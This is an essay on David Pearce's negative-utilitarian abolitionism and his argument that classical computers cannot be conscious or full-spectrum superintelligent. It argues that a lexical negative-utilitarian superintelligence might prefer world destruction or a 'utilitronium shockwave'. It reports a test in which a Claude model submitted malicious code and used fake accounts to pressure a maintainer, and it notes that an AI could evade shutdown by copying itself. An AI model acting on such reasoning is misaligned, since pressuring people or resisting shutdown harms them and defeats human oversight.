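Other writers have since criticised CEV without adopting Pearce's goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that imagining a single hidden goal for humanity is useful. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV would let an AI deceive people if idealised humans approved, and proposes making honesty a fixed requirement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes closest to Pearce, suggesting that AI may eventually need an ethical framework that covers animals and digital minds.

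### Raising set-points instead

Pearce suggests raising everyone's hedonic set-point, as an alternative or a complement to CEV. He argues that this is neutral between ethical theories and between religions. "Neutral" is too strong, since he admitted earlier that abolition conflicts with the ethics of the major religions. But many people with different values could accept a better mood more easily than someone else's idea of utopia.

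Raising hedonic set-points works better as a complement to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) than as an alternative. CEV is a way to decide what an AI should do, and raising set-points is one possible decision. Someone would still have to specify what the AI should do about people who refused to have their set-points raised.

Pearce also admits that neither CEV nor higher hedonic set-points are likely to be achieved in time if an intelligence explosion is as close as some people claim. This is a serious problem for his programme, which he expects to take centuries. If superintelligence arrives in decades, people with today's set-points will have to choose its goals.

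### Four possible worlds

Suppose a superintelligence can produce any of four worlds. The table uses invented figures, with happiness and suffering in the same units.

| World | Happiness | Suffering | Classical utilitarian ranking | Strict negative utilitarian ranking | Lexical negative utilitarian ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 100 | 60 | 3rd | Last | 4th |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 4th | Joint 1st | 3rd |
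| Recalibrated | 300 | 0 | 2nd | Joint 1st | 2nd |
| Hedonium | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1st | Joint 1st | 1st |

Pearce hopes for the recalibrated world, in which people and animals live on gradients of bliss. In the hedonium world, a "utilitronium shockwave" has spread through space and converted everything into matter optimised for bliss. Pearce acknowledges that this would eliminate all existing life. He wonders whether a superintelligence would share people's belief in lasting personal identity. If it didn't, it might not see the conversion as killing anyone.

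Classical utilitarians subtract suffering from happiness, so they must prefer hedonium by an enormous margin. Strict negative utilitarians consider only suffering, so they can't choose between the last three worlds. Lexical negative utilitarians consider suffering first and use happiness to break ties, so they also prefer hedonium.

Pearce accepts the label "lexical negative utilitarian". But he also told Joy that negative utilitarianism, unlike classical utilitarianism, doesn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation with a utilitronium shockwave. These two statements conflict if utilitarianism requires the best available outcome, as it is usually understood to. The recalibrated and hedonium worlds both contain no suffering, so happiness breaks the tie in favour of hedonium.

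He could reply that the conversion would cause suffering. A lexical negative utilitarian would reject it for even one unit of suffering. But this objection wouldn't apply to a machine that could convert everyone instantly and without warning.

Pearce may instead be a strict negative utilitarian. He said in the same interview that ending experience below hedonic zero is all that ethically matters, and that he had learned the word "lexical" from Wikipedia. A strict view neither requires nor forbids the shockwave. It also ranks an empty universe equally with the paradise he has spent thirty years recommending. His argument that bliss is the surest protection against boredom and disappointment doesn't change that ranking, because an empty universe contains no boredom or disappointment.

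The best repair is probably to say that extra happiness makes the world better but nobody has a duty to create it. Pearce could then prefer paradise to emptiness without being obliged to create hedonium. But he would have to give up the rule that one must always produce the best outcome, which is a large part of what makes a view utilitarian.

Exact ties would be rare in any case. Suppose suffering has a one-in-a-million chance of returning to the recalibrated world and no chance of returning in the empty one. A lexical negative utilitarian who compares worlds by expected suffering must then choose the empty world, however blissful the recalibrated one is. Pearce wants multiple genetic safeguards against any return of suffering, but they could hardly reduce the chance to exactly zero.

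### The case for destroying the world

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that negative utilitarianism would support destroying the world. As Toby Ord explains in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), even a violent end would cause much less suffering than everyday life otherwise would. Simon Knutsson (2017) traces the argument to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory.

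Pearce accepts part of this. He thinks it would have been better if life as evolution made it had never existed. But in *The Pinprick Argument* (BLTC Research, 2005), he denies that negative utilitarians should try to end it. One of his reasons is that nobody could plan the extinction of all life painlessly, because even thinking about it would distress people. This reason is weak, because a negative utilitarian would still have to destroy the world if doing so caused 10 units of suffering and prevented 60.

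His better reason is that the plan would fail. He guessed in 2005 that there were at most a few thousand negative utilitarians in the world. They could never persuade everyone else, and nobody was likely to build a doomsday device. Plotting would cause suffering for nothing, so negative utilitarians should oppose it. They would do more good by campaigning for happiness, which other people already want for themselves and their children.

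That answer is good for a human being but poor for a superintelligence, which might not need to persuade anybody and might be able to build the device. Pearce told Joy that "the world has no OFF switch", but also that killing everything would be easier than reprogramming the biosphere. He also said that if AI soon killed everyone, as Yudkowsky fears, this would "elegantly align" with traditional negative utilitarianism, but that "sadly" he doesn't expect it to happen.

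A superintelligence, unlike human plotters, could create the recalibrated world itself, but this would take time. If the world contained 60 units of suffering a year, and the AI reduced that steadily to zero over ten years, the transition would involve 300 units. Instant, painless destruction would involve none. A lexical negative utilitarian machine would therefore create the recalibrated world only if doing so involved no more suffering than killing everyone.

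Knutsson mentions some counterarguments. Life that suffers might evolve again, or aliens might colonise the space that humans would have used and cause more suffering there. An attempt to kill everyone with AI could also fill space with new sentient beings. These are good reasons for a person to be cautious if they can't control what the AI does next. They are much weaker reasons for the AI itself, if it survives and can keep watch.

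Utilitarians sometimes say that good people should develop a settled refusal to kill, because calculating case by case leads to worse results. Knutsson replies that this doesn't make killing wrong when it really would have the best result, and that the best dispositions for a dictator may differ from those for an ordinary citizen. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a superintelligence. Pearce's practical replies fail when the agent is a superintelligence rather than a human. A separate rule against killing could help, and Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* notes that many people combine a priority for suffering with values that forbid destroying the world. But an AI with such a rule would no longer be a pure negative utilitarian.

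Knutsson mainly argues that classical utilitarians can't fairly object to the killing that negative utilitarianism implies, because their own theory has similar implications. It implies that someone should painlessly kill everyone on Earth, or even everyone in a paradise, if their replacements would have slightly more total happiness. Replacing the recalibrated world with hedonium is an extreme case. Knutsson considers such killing worse than the negative utilitarian's, because killing to prevent something terrible is generally easier to justify than killing to create more happiness.

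This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of classical utilitarianism, but it doesn't help against people who reject both. Knutsson also defends his view by denying that any experience is above neutral. Pearce can't use that defence because his whole programme depends on such experiences.

### One pinprick in paradise

The pinprick argument uses a case without the horrors that make negative utilitarianism attractive. In Ord's version, someone in a utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, but the smell of the rose more than makes up for it. A lexical negative utilitarian must still prefer a world where everyone is reduced to potatoes and muzak, if that would prevent the prick.

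Pearce took this more seriously than the world-destruction argument. He considered replying that a pinprick isn't real suffering, but thought that reply looked ad hoc because any cut-off would be arbitrary. He pointed out that evolution shaped people's moral intuitions to spread their genes, and that some people in extreme pain would rather die. He eventually conceded that it was "unclear how the intellectual coherence of NU can be restored".

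He also tried to turn the argument against classical utilitarians, saying that if the world's pleasures and pains were exactly balanced, they would have to destroy it after one more pinprick. But the cases aren't really alike, because that pinprick tips a balance between two almost equal totals, while for a lexical negative utilitarian a pinprick outweighs a million units of happiness.

A natural fallback is that only suffering above some threshold cannot be outweighed by happiness. Ord understood Pearce to hold a view like this and argues against it. His argument uses a long series of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each is only finitely many times worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. Enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so still more should outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender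 of the threshold must accept a sudden jump in badness somewhere in the series, for instance between two pains that hardly anyone could tell apart.

Ord thinks his strongest objection applies to every version of negative utilitarianism. People put up with hunger to see the end of a film, or run hard to catch a bus to the theatre. If everyone wanted to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, a negative utilitarian might have to stop them, even though stopping them would make every one of them worse off. Pearce himself notes that starving rats that won't cross an electrified grid for food will cross it to stimulate their brains' reward systems. He says this should qualify the intuition that the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure, though he still gives pain moral priority.

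### Can any amount of happiness make up for torture?

Ord calls negative utilitarianism a "non-starter" in mainstream philosophy. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers with a list of academics who have held negative utilitarian or similar views. Many more accept some moral asymmetry between suffering and happiness without being utilitarians.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows why the threshold view is hard to dismiss. He derives it from two claims that many people would accept:

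- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living.
- However many good lives are added to the world, adding enough lives that are barely not worth living alongside them makes the world worse overall.

He also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. With these assumptions, he can strengthen the first claim so that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any given number of wonderful lives, and one tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives. So one tortured life outweighs any number of wonderful ones.

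Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, because it seems to make extinction desirable. But the alternatives are also hard to accept. Dropping the assumption that all populations are comparable helps little, since enough tortured lives would still outweigh any number of good ones. Perhaps ten billion would be enough, a tiny fraction of the 10^28 future people in one estimate he cites. Someone who rejects the first claim, as Ord's series of pains suggests, will probably have to say that enough slightly bad lives are worse than billions of lives of torture. Someone who rejects the second must say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones.

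The argument establishes less than Pearce needs. It concerns whole lives of terrible suffering, so it doesn't apply to the pinprick. It is also only about which outcomes are better, and people may have other reasons to preserve humanity. Pearce tells Joy that negative utilitarians will always "walk away from Omelas", the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the citizens are using the child. He imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but that rescuing her would destroy the city. In that case, he no longer feels that the city must be sacrificed.

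His second claim matters especially for an AI that counts every animal. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. If the claim is true and these animals' lives are slightly worse than nothing, their lives could outweigh all the good human lives today, even if none of the animals ever suffers anything like torture.

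## Could a digital computer be the superintelligence Pearce has in mind?

Pearce thinks not. He expects computers to become extraordinarily capable, but argues that they will never feel anything, and that a mind without feelings is ignorant of too much to count as superintelligent. He hopes instead for a superintelligence descended from human beings. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce predicts that people will use AI to rewrite their own genes and brains, and that each improvement will help them make the next.

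### Rewriting genes or rewriting code

Parents who choose their children's genes would start this process, but Pearce expects it to speed up once adults edit their own cells. They would use AI to predict what an edit would do, become a little smarter by making it, and then design better edits and better AI. Brain implants would give them direct access to the knowledge stored in the AI.

One of his examples shows how complicated this could get. Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might have to add a low-pain version of SCN9A to compensate, which could have its own side effects.

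In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce contrasts his prediction with two better-known ones. The mathematician I. J. Good and later Yudkowsky expected software to improve its own code until it was far more intelligent than humans. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, eventually by "uploading" themselves, which means scanning a brain and running it as a program.

Software has an advantage in speed. Pearce allows hundreds and perhaps thousands of years for changes that pass from parent to child, and he admits that proper trials of genetic enhancement in humans would take decades. He expects impatient "biohackers" to skip them, with some personal tragedies as a result. Self-improving software has not arrived either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human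 one. But researchers can rerun a failed software experiment within days, whereas a mistake in an embryo might take twenty years to show and would harm a person. AI helps with both genetic and software self-improvement, so software will probably get further first. Pearce therefore needs to show that software can't become the kind of superintelligence he means, however fast it improves.

### Six criteria

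He calls that kind full-spectrum superintelligence, a mind that masters both formal reasoning and the nature of conscious experience. Pearce offers six provisional criteria for it:

1. It joins separate features into whole objects, and runs a unified simulation of its surroundings in almost real time.
2. It has a self, or something that does the same job, so that there is someone to be intelligent.
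3. It understands other minds, including what one person believes that another person hopes or fears.
4. It can tell what is important from what is trivial.
5. It can reason and solve problems in many kinds of consciousness, such as dreams, psychedelic states and a bat's experience of echolocation.
6. It has the mathematical and verbal reasoning that IQ tests measure.

In 2012 he thought that faster computers would clearly help only with the sixth. (He calls this ability "autistic" and claims that autistic people can't understand their own minds, which is untrue of the many who describe them very well.)

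To show why the fifth matters, he imagines a tribe of brilliant reasoners who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that produces visual experiences and is then convinced that they are important. The others think he has gone mad, and logic could not show them what they are missing. Pearce thinks a digital computer is in the same position with respect to all experience. Experience is part of the natural world, he argues, so a system that cannot learn about it cannot be superintelligent.

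This is a fair point about knowledge, but it matters less for power. Pearce also accepts the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A blind person can be a formidable general, and a machine might outdo everyone at engineering, war and politics without knowing what red looks like.

### Would understanding pain make a mind kind?

Pearce argues that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be benevolent because it would fully represent everyone's point of view. Sociopaths know that their victims suffer and don't care, which suggests that knowledge isn't enough. Pearce replies that their knowledge is incomplete. He compares them with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel touch or pain when they see it happen to someone else. Such people can't wantonly hurt others, he argues, and a superintelligence would have a perfected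 form of the condition that covered every sentient being.

It would also know that agony matters. Pearce doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" makes sense, so anyone who thinks that your agony doesn't matter hasn't represented it properly. A person whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first deciding whether they should. Pearce suggests that a superintelligence would respond similarly to all the suffering it could reach.

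But feeling a stranger's burn differs from having one's own hand in the fire, because a person can end the feeling by helping the stranger, looking away, or killing the stranger. A superintelligence that can edit its own mind could stop copying other people's pain. The human evidence is also discouraging, since Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues found in 2016 that people with mirror-touch synaesthesia were no more empathetic than others.

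Pearce's argument conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could predict exactly how people would suffer if it took their resources, and how they would try to stop it, and use those predictions to make more paperclips. Pearce would say it hadn't understood their suffering. He may be right if understanding suffering means feeling it, but the AI needs only the predictions to pursue its goal.

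Pearce told Joy that the thesis is wrong about suffering, since he regards the badness of suffering as an objective fact. Even if it is a fact, an agent might know it and not care. Pearce accepts something close to the thesis for computers, since he says that people can program AI to do immoral philosophy as easily as moral philosophy, so the real disagreement is about minds that can feel.

Pearce has built much of the benevolence into his definition of superintelligence. In the 2012 paper, a full-spectrum superintelligence grasps all perspectives "and acts accordingly", and Pearce suggests that one criterion might be spreading extremely valuable experiences across the cosmos. A mind that understood everybody's pain and did nothing would not qualify, however clever it was. But this follows from how Pearce uses the word "superintelligent", and doesn't show that a very capable, conscious mind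 would have to be kind.

Pearce's plan to abolish unpleasant experience makes the problem worse. If people blind from birth can't know what sight is like, then posthumans who have never felt pain can't know what agony is like, and they would lack the knowledge that is supposed to make them kind. If they felt every creature's agony in order to understand it, each agony would be felt twice, which a negative utilitarian can hardly want. Perhaps a few volunteers could suffer briefly and report back, but the rest would then be relying on testimony, as a computer could.

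### The binding argument

Pearce's case against conscious computers depends on phenomenal binding, the joining of many separate features into one conscious experience. When someone watches football, different groups of brain cells process colour, shape and movement, yet the person sees whole players on one pitch. Brain damage can disrupt this, as in simultanagnosia, where people can see only one object at a time.

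In *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), Vinding and Pearce discuss the argument at length. Magnus Vinding, who writes about how to reduce suffering, summarised it in four steps, and Pearce agreed with them all. With his claim about computers added, it runs as follows:

1. A person's experience at any moment is unified.
2. The mind is physical, and nothing over and above the physical.
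3. So the unity of experience must match a physical state that is itself unified, and not a collection of separate parts.
4. Only quantum-coherent states are unified in this way.
5. A classical computer works only because its bits are effectively separate and definite.
6. So no classical computer, whatever program it runs, has a unified experience.

Pearce believes that experience is what physical stuff is like in itself, so he can't rule out tiny specks of experience in a silicon chip. He asks readers to imagine replacing every 1 and 0 in a program with one of these specks. Running the program faster, or making it more complicated, would still leave only separate specks. In his interview with Joy, Pearce applies this argument to large language models and even to a complete digital copy of a brain. The copy might reproduce a person's behaviour, as a written record reproduces the moves of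 a chess game, but it would feel nothing.

Functionalists, who think that mental states are defined by what they do, would reject premise 3. For them, an experience is unified if information about colour, shape and movement is available together to guide speech, memory and action. This view is compatible with physicalism. A chess program's plan is nothing more than its circuits, but no single circuit has to look like a plan. Pearce answers that 1.3 billion Chinese people could exchange signals all day without becoming one mind. Many readers will share that intuition, but 86 billion brain cells do form one mind, even though their exchanging signals seems no more likely to produce one.

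Functionalists also ask what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with chips that did the same job. The person would still insist that nothing had changed. Pearce's best reply is that the chips couldn't do exactly the same job, because consciousness has effects. He argues that if it had none, nobody would talk about it. This is a good argument against the view that consciousness has no effects, but it doesn't show that the effects of consciousness require quantum physics.

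Premise 4 is also open to doubt. When Vinding asked why a synchronised electromagnetic field wouldn't be unified enough, Pearce described a light source whose waves vary at random, which is a different case. Vinding points out that someone could accept the first three premises, stay undecided about the fourth, and still doubt that today's computers have minds. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth raised a similar doubt without appealing to quantum physics, arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive.

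### Is the brain too hot?

In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states that is itself a single state. Contact with the surroundings disrupts the superposition, and the system then behaves like an ordinary collection of parts. This process, called decoherence, happens very fast in anything as warm and wet as a brain.

Pearce reports the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that coherence in the brain lasts no more than about 10^-13 seconds. People take roughly a tenth of a second to notice anything, about a trillion times longer. The 10^-13 figure is the longest in the range that Tegmark published in 2000. For a neuron that is both firing and not firing, which is closer to what Pearce needs, Tegmark calculated about 10^-20 seconds.

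Pearce accepts that coherence is this brief but denies that it matters. He suggests that each coherent state is like one frame of a film, and that the brain runs through about 10^13 of them a second. But a film looks continuous because the viewer's eyes and brain are slower than the projector, and Pearce's account has no separate viewer, since he thinks the frames are the mind. He gave a better answer earlier, in *Quantum computing* (Pearce, 2010), where he proposed that a single frame could contain hundreds of milliseconds of experienced time, much as a small piece of brain can contain the experience of a huge landscape.

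Distance seems a harder problem than time. Light travels only about 0.03 millimetres in 10^-13 seconds, and the brain areas that process colour and movement can be centimetres apart. Coherence would vanish before any influence could pass between them, so it is hard to see what would join the two areas in one state.

Pearce also has to explain why these states would form an orderly picture of the world rather than noise. He appeals to quantum Darwinism, the physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory that the environment favours some quantum states over others. He told Vinding that he would love to read a paper on how this works in the brain but isn't capable of writing it.

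*Non-Materialist Physicalism* proposes a test. Scientists would grow a network of neurons in a dish, train it to recognise various inputs, and note which neurons fire together for each one. They would then look for interference, the pattern that reveals a superposition, at timescales below a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Pearce predicts that the interference would perfectly match the neurons that had fired together. If the scientists found no interference, or interference unrelated to those neurons, he would be wrong.

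Nobody can run this experiment on neurons yet. By early 2026 physicists in Vienna had shown interference in clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, but a neuron has trillions of atoms and has to stay warm to work. The experiment would also need a control, such as a chip trained on the same task. If the chip showed the same match between its active parts and its interference pattern, the result couldn't distinguish a mind from a computer. Even a match found only in neurons would leave open whether superposition unifies experience, so the test could refute Pearce's theory much more easily than confirm it.

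### Looking for consciousness in language models

Most researchers who look for consciousness in AI start from functionalism. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, 2025) draws a checklist from scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system broadcasts information to many specialised parts at once. A system that met every item wouldn't persuade Pearce that it was conscious, because a classical computer could do all of it without binding anything.

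Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a more direct experiment in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into running Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best models named the concept about 20% of the time. This counts against Pearce's 2012 claim that classical computers have no insight into themselves, if insight means being able to report on one's own internal states, but it doesn't show that the models felt anything. In January 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities combined evidence from many competing views of consciousness and found that it weighed against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively.

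Pearce is less certain than his use of the word "zombies" suggests. He told Vinding that his quantum theory is "a hypothesis, no more". He told Joy that the abolitionist project "would be transformed" if classical computers can have unified minds that feel pleasure and pain. Ending suffering would then mean changing or forbidding some programs as well as editing genes.

### How have his predictions held up?

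Pearce always expected machines to get better at mathematics, and they have. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

His doubts about perception and action have fared worse. In 2010 Pearce called even the most sophisticated robots "lame in a real-world setting" and predicted that classical computers would never efficiently do complex real-world tasks that require binding. Two years later he wrote that moving around a hostile environment, which animals do easily, would keep the fastest classical supercomputer busy "until Doomsday". By 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers through several American cities, among cyclists, roadworks and jaywalkers. That year, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which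 generates a simulated world from a written description and lets a user move around in it in real time.

Perception is still a relative weakness of AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. This could give Pearce's view some support, but not much, because the best models gave so few wrong answers.

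He could also say that driving never required binding, and he has always allowed that programmers might find workarounds. But that reply would make his prediction impossible to disprove, because he could say the same of any task a computer does well. It would also weaken his account of evolution, in which animals developed unified experience because they couldn't cope with a fast-changing world without it.

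Pearce argued that machines would struggle to predict people, and that a rogue AI would fall victim to the "low cunning of Machiavellian apes". James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, though it was worse at recognising a faux pas. More recent models can also act deceptively. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that in a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

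Pearce wrote in 2012 that it was "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether machines would ever match humans at modelling the world and reading minds. In 2025 he told Joy that he had been "as blindsided by the transformer revolution in AI as everyone else", referring to the design behind modern language models. He now expects unfeeling AI to argue for abolitionism more convincingly than he can, but he still denies that it has knowledge of experience from the inside. *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, his 2024 set of slides, accordingly presents digital superintelligence as one ingredient of the full-spectrum kind, along with brain implants and genetically rewritten minds.

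### Unfeeling and dangerous

None of this would make an unconscious AI safe. Pearce accepts that such an AI could fill the world with hedonium, or with its opposite, "dolorium", without understanding what it was doing. It would need only a goal and a good enough model of how to achieve it. People couldn't appeal to its compassion either, because on his view it can't have any.

Pearce used to think that people could simply switch off a superintelligent computer they disliked. In his 2020 chapter, he argued that to prevent this, the computer would have to watch people everywhere and anticipate or influence what they did, which he considered computationally intractable. But an AI might only have to copy itself to another machine or persuade a few people to leave it on, neither of which requires predicting everyone perfectly. Pearce thought the greater danger was people using AI as a weapon against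 each other. That danger is real, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an AI preventing people from switching it off.

The Mythos test is a small example of the gap between knowing and caring. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Pearce can say that the model didn't really understand harm, but that wouldn't have helped the maintainer.

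If Pearce is right about binding, even an AI with a kind-sounding goal could go badly wrong. If its designers believed digital minds could be happy and told it to create as much happiness as possible, it might replace every living thing with computers running programs meant to be blissful, leaving no one to experience any happiness.
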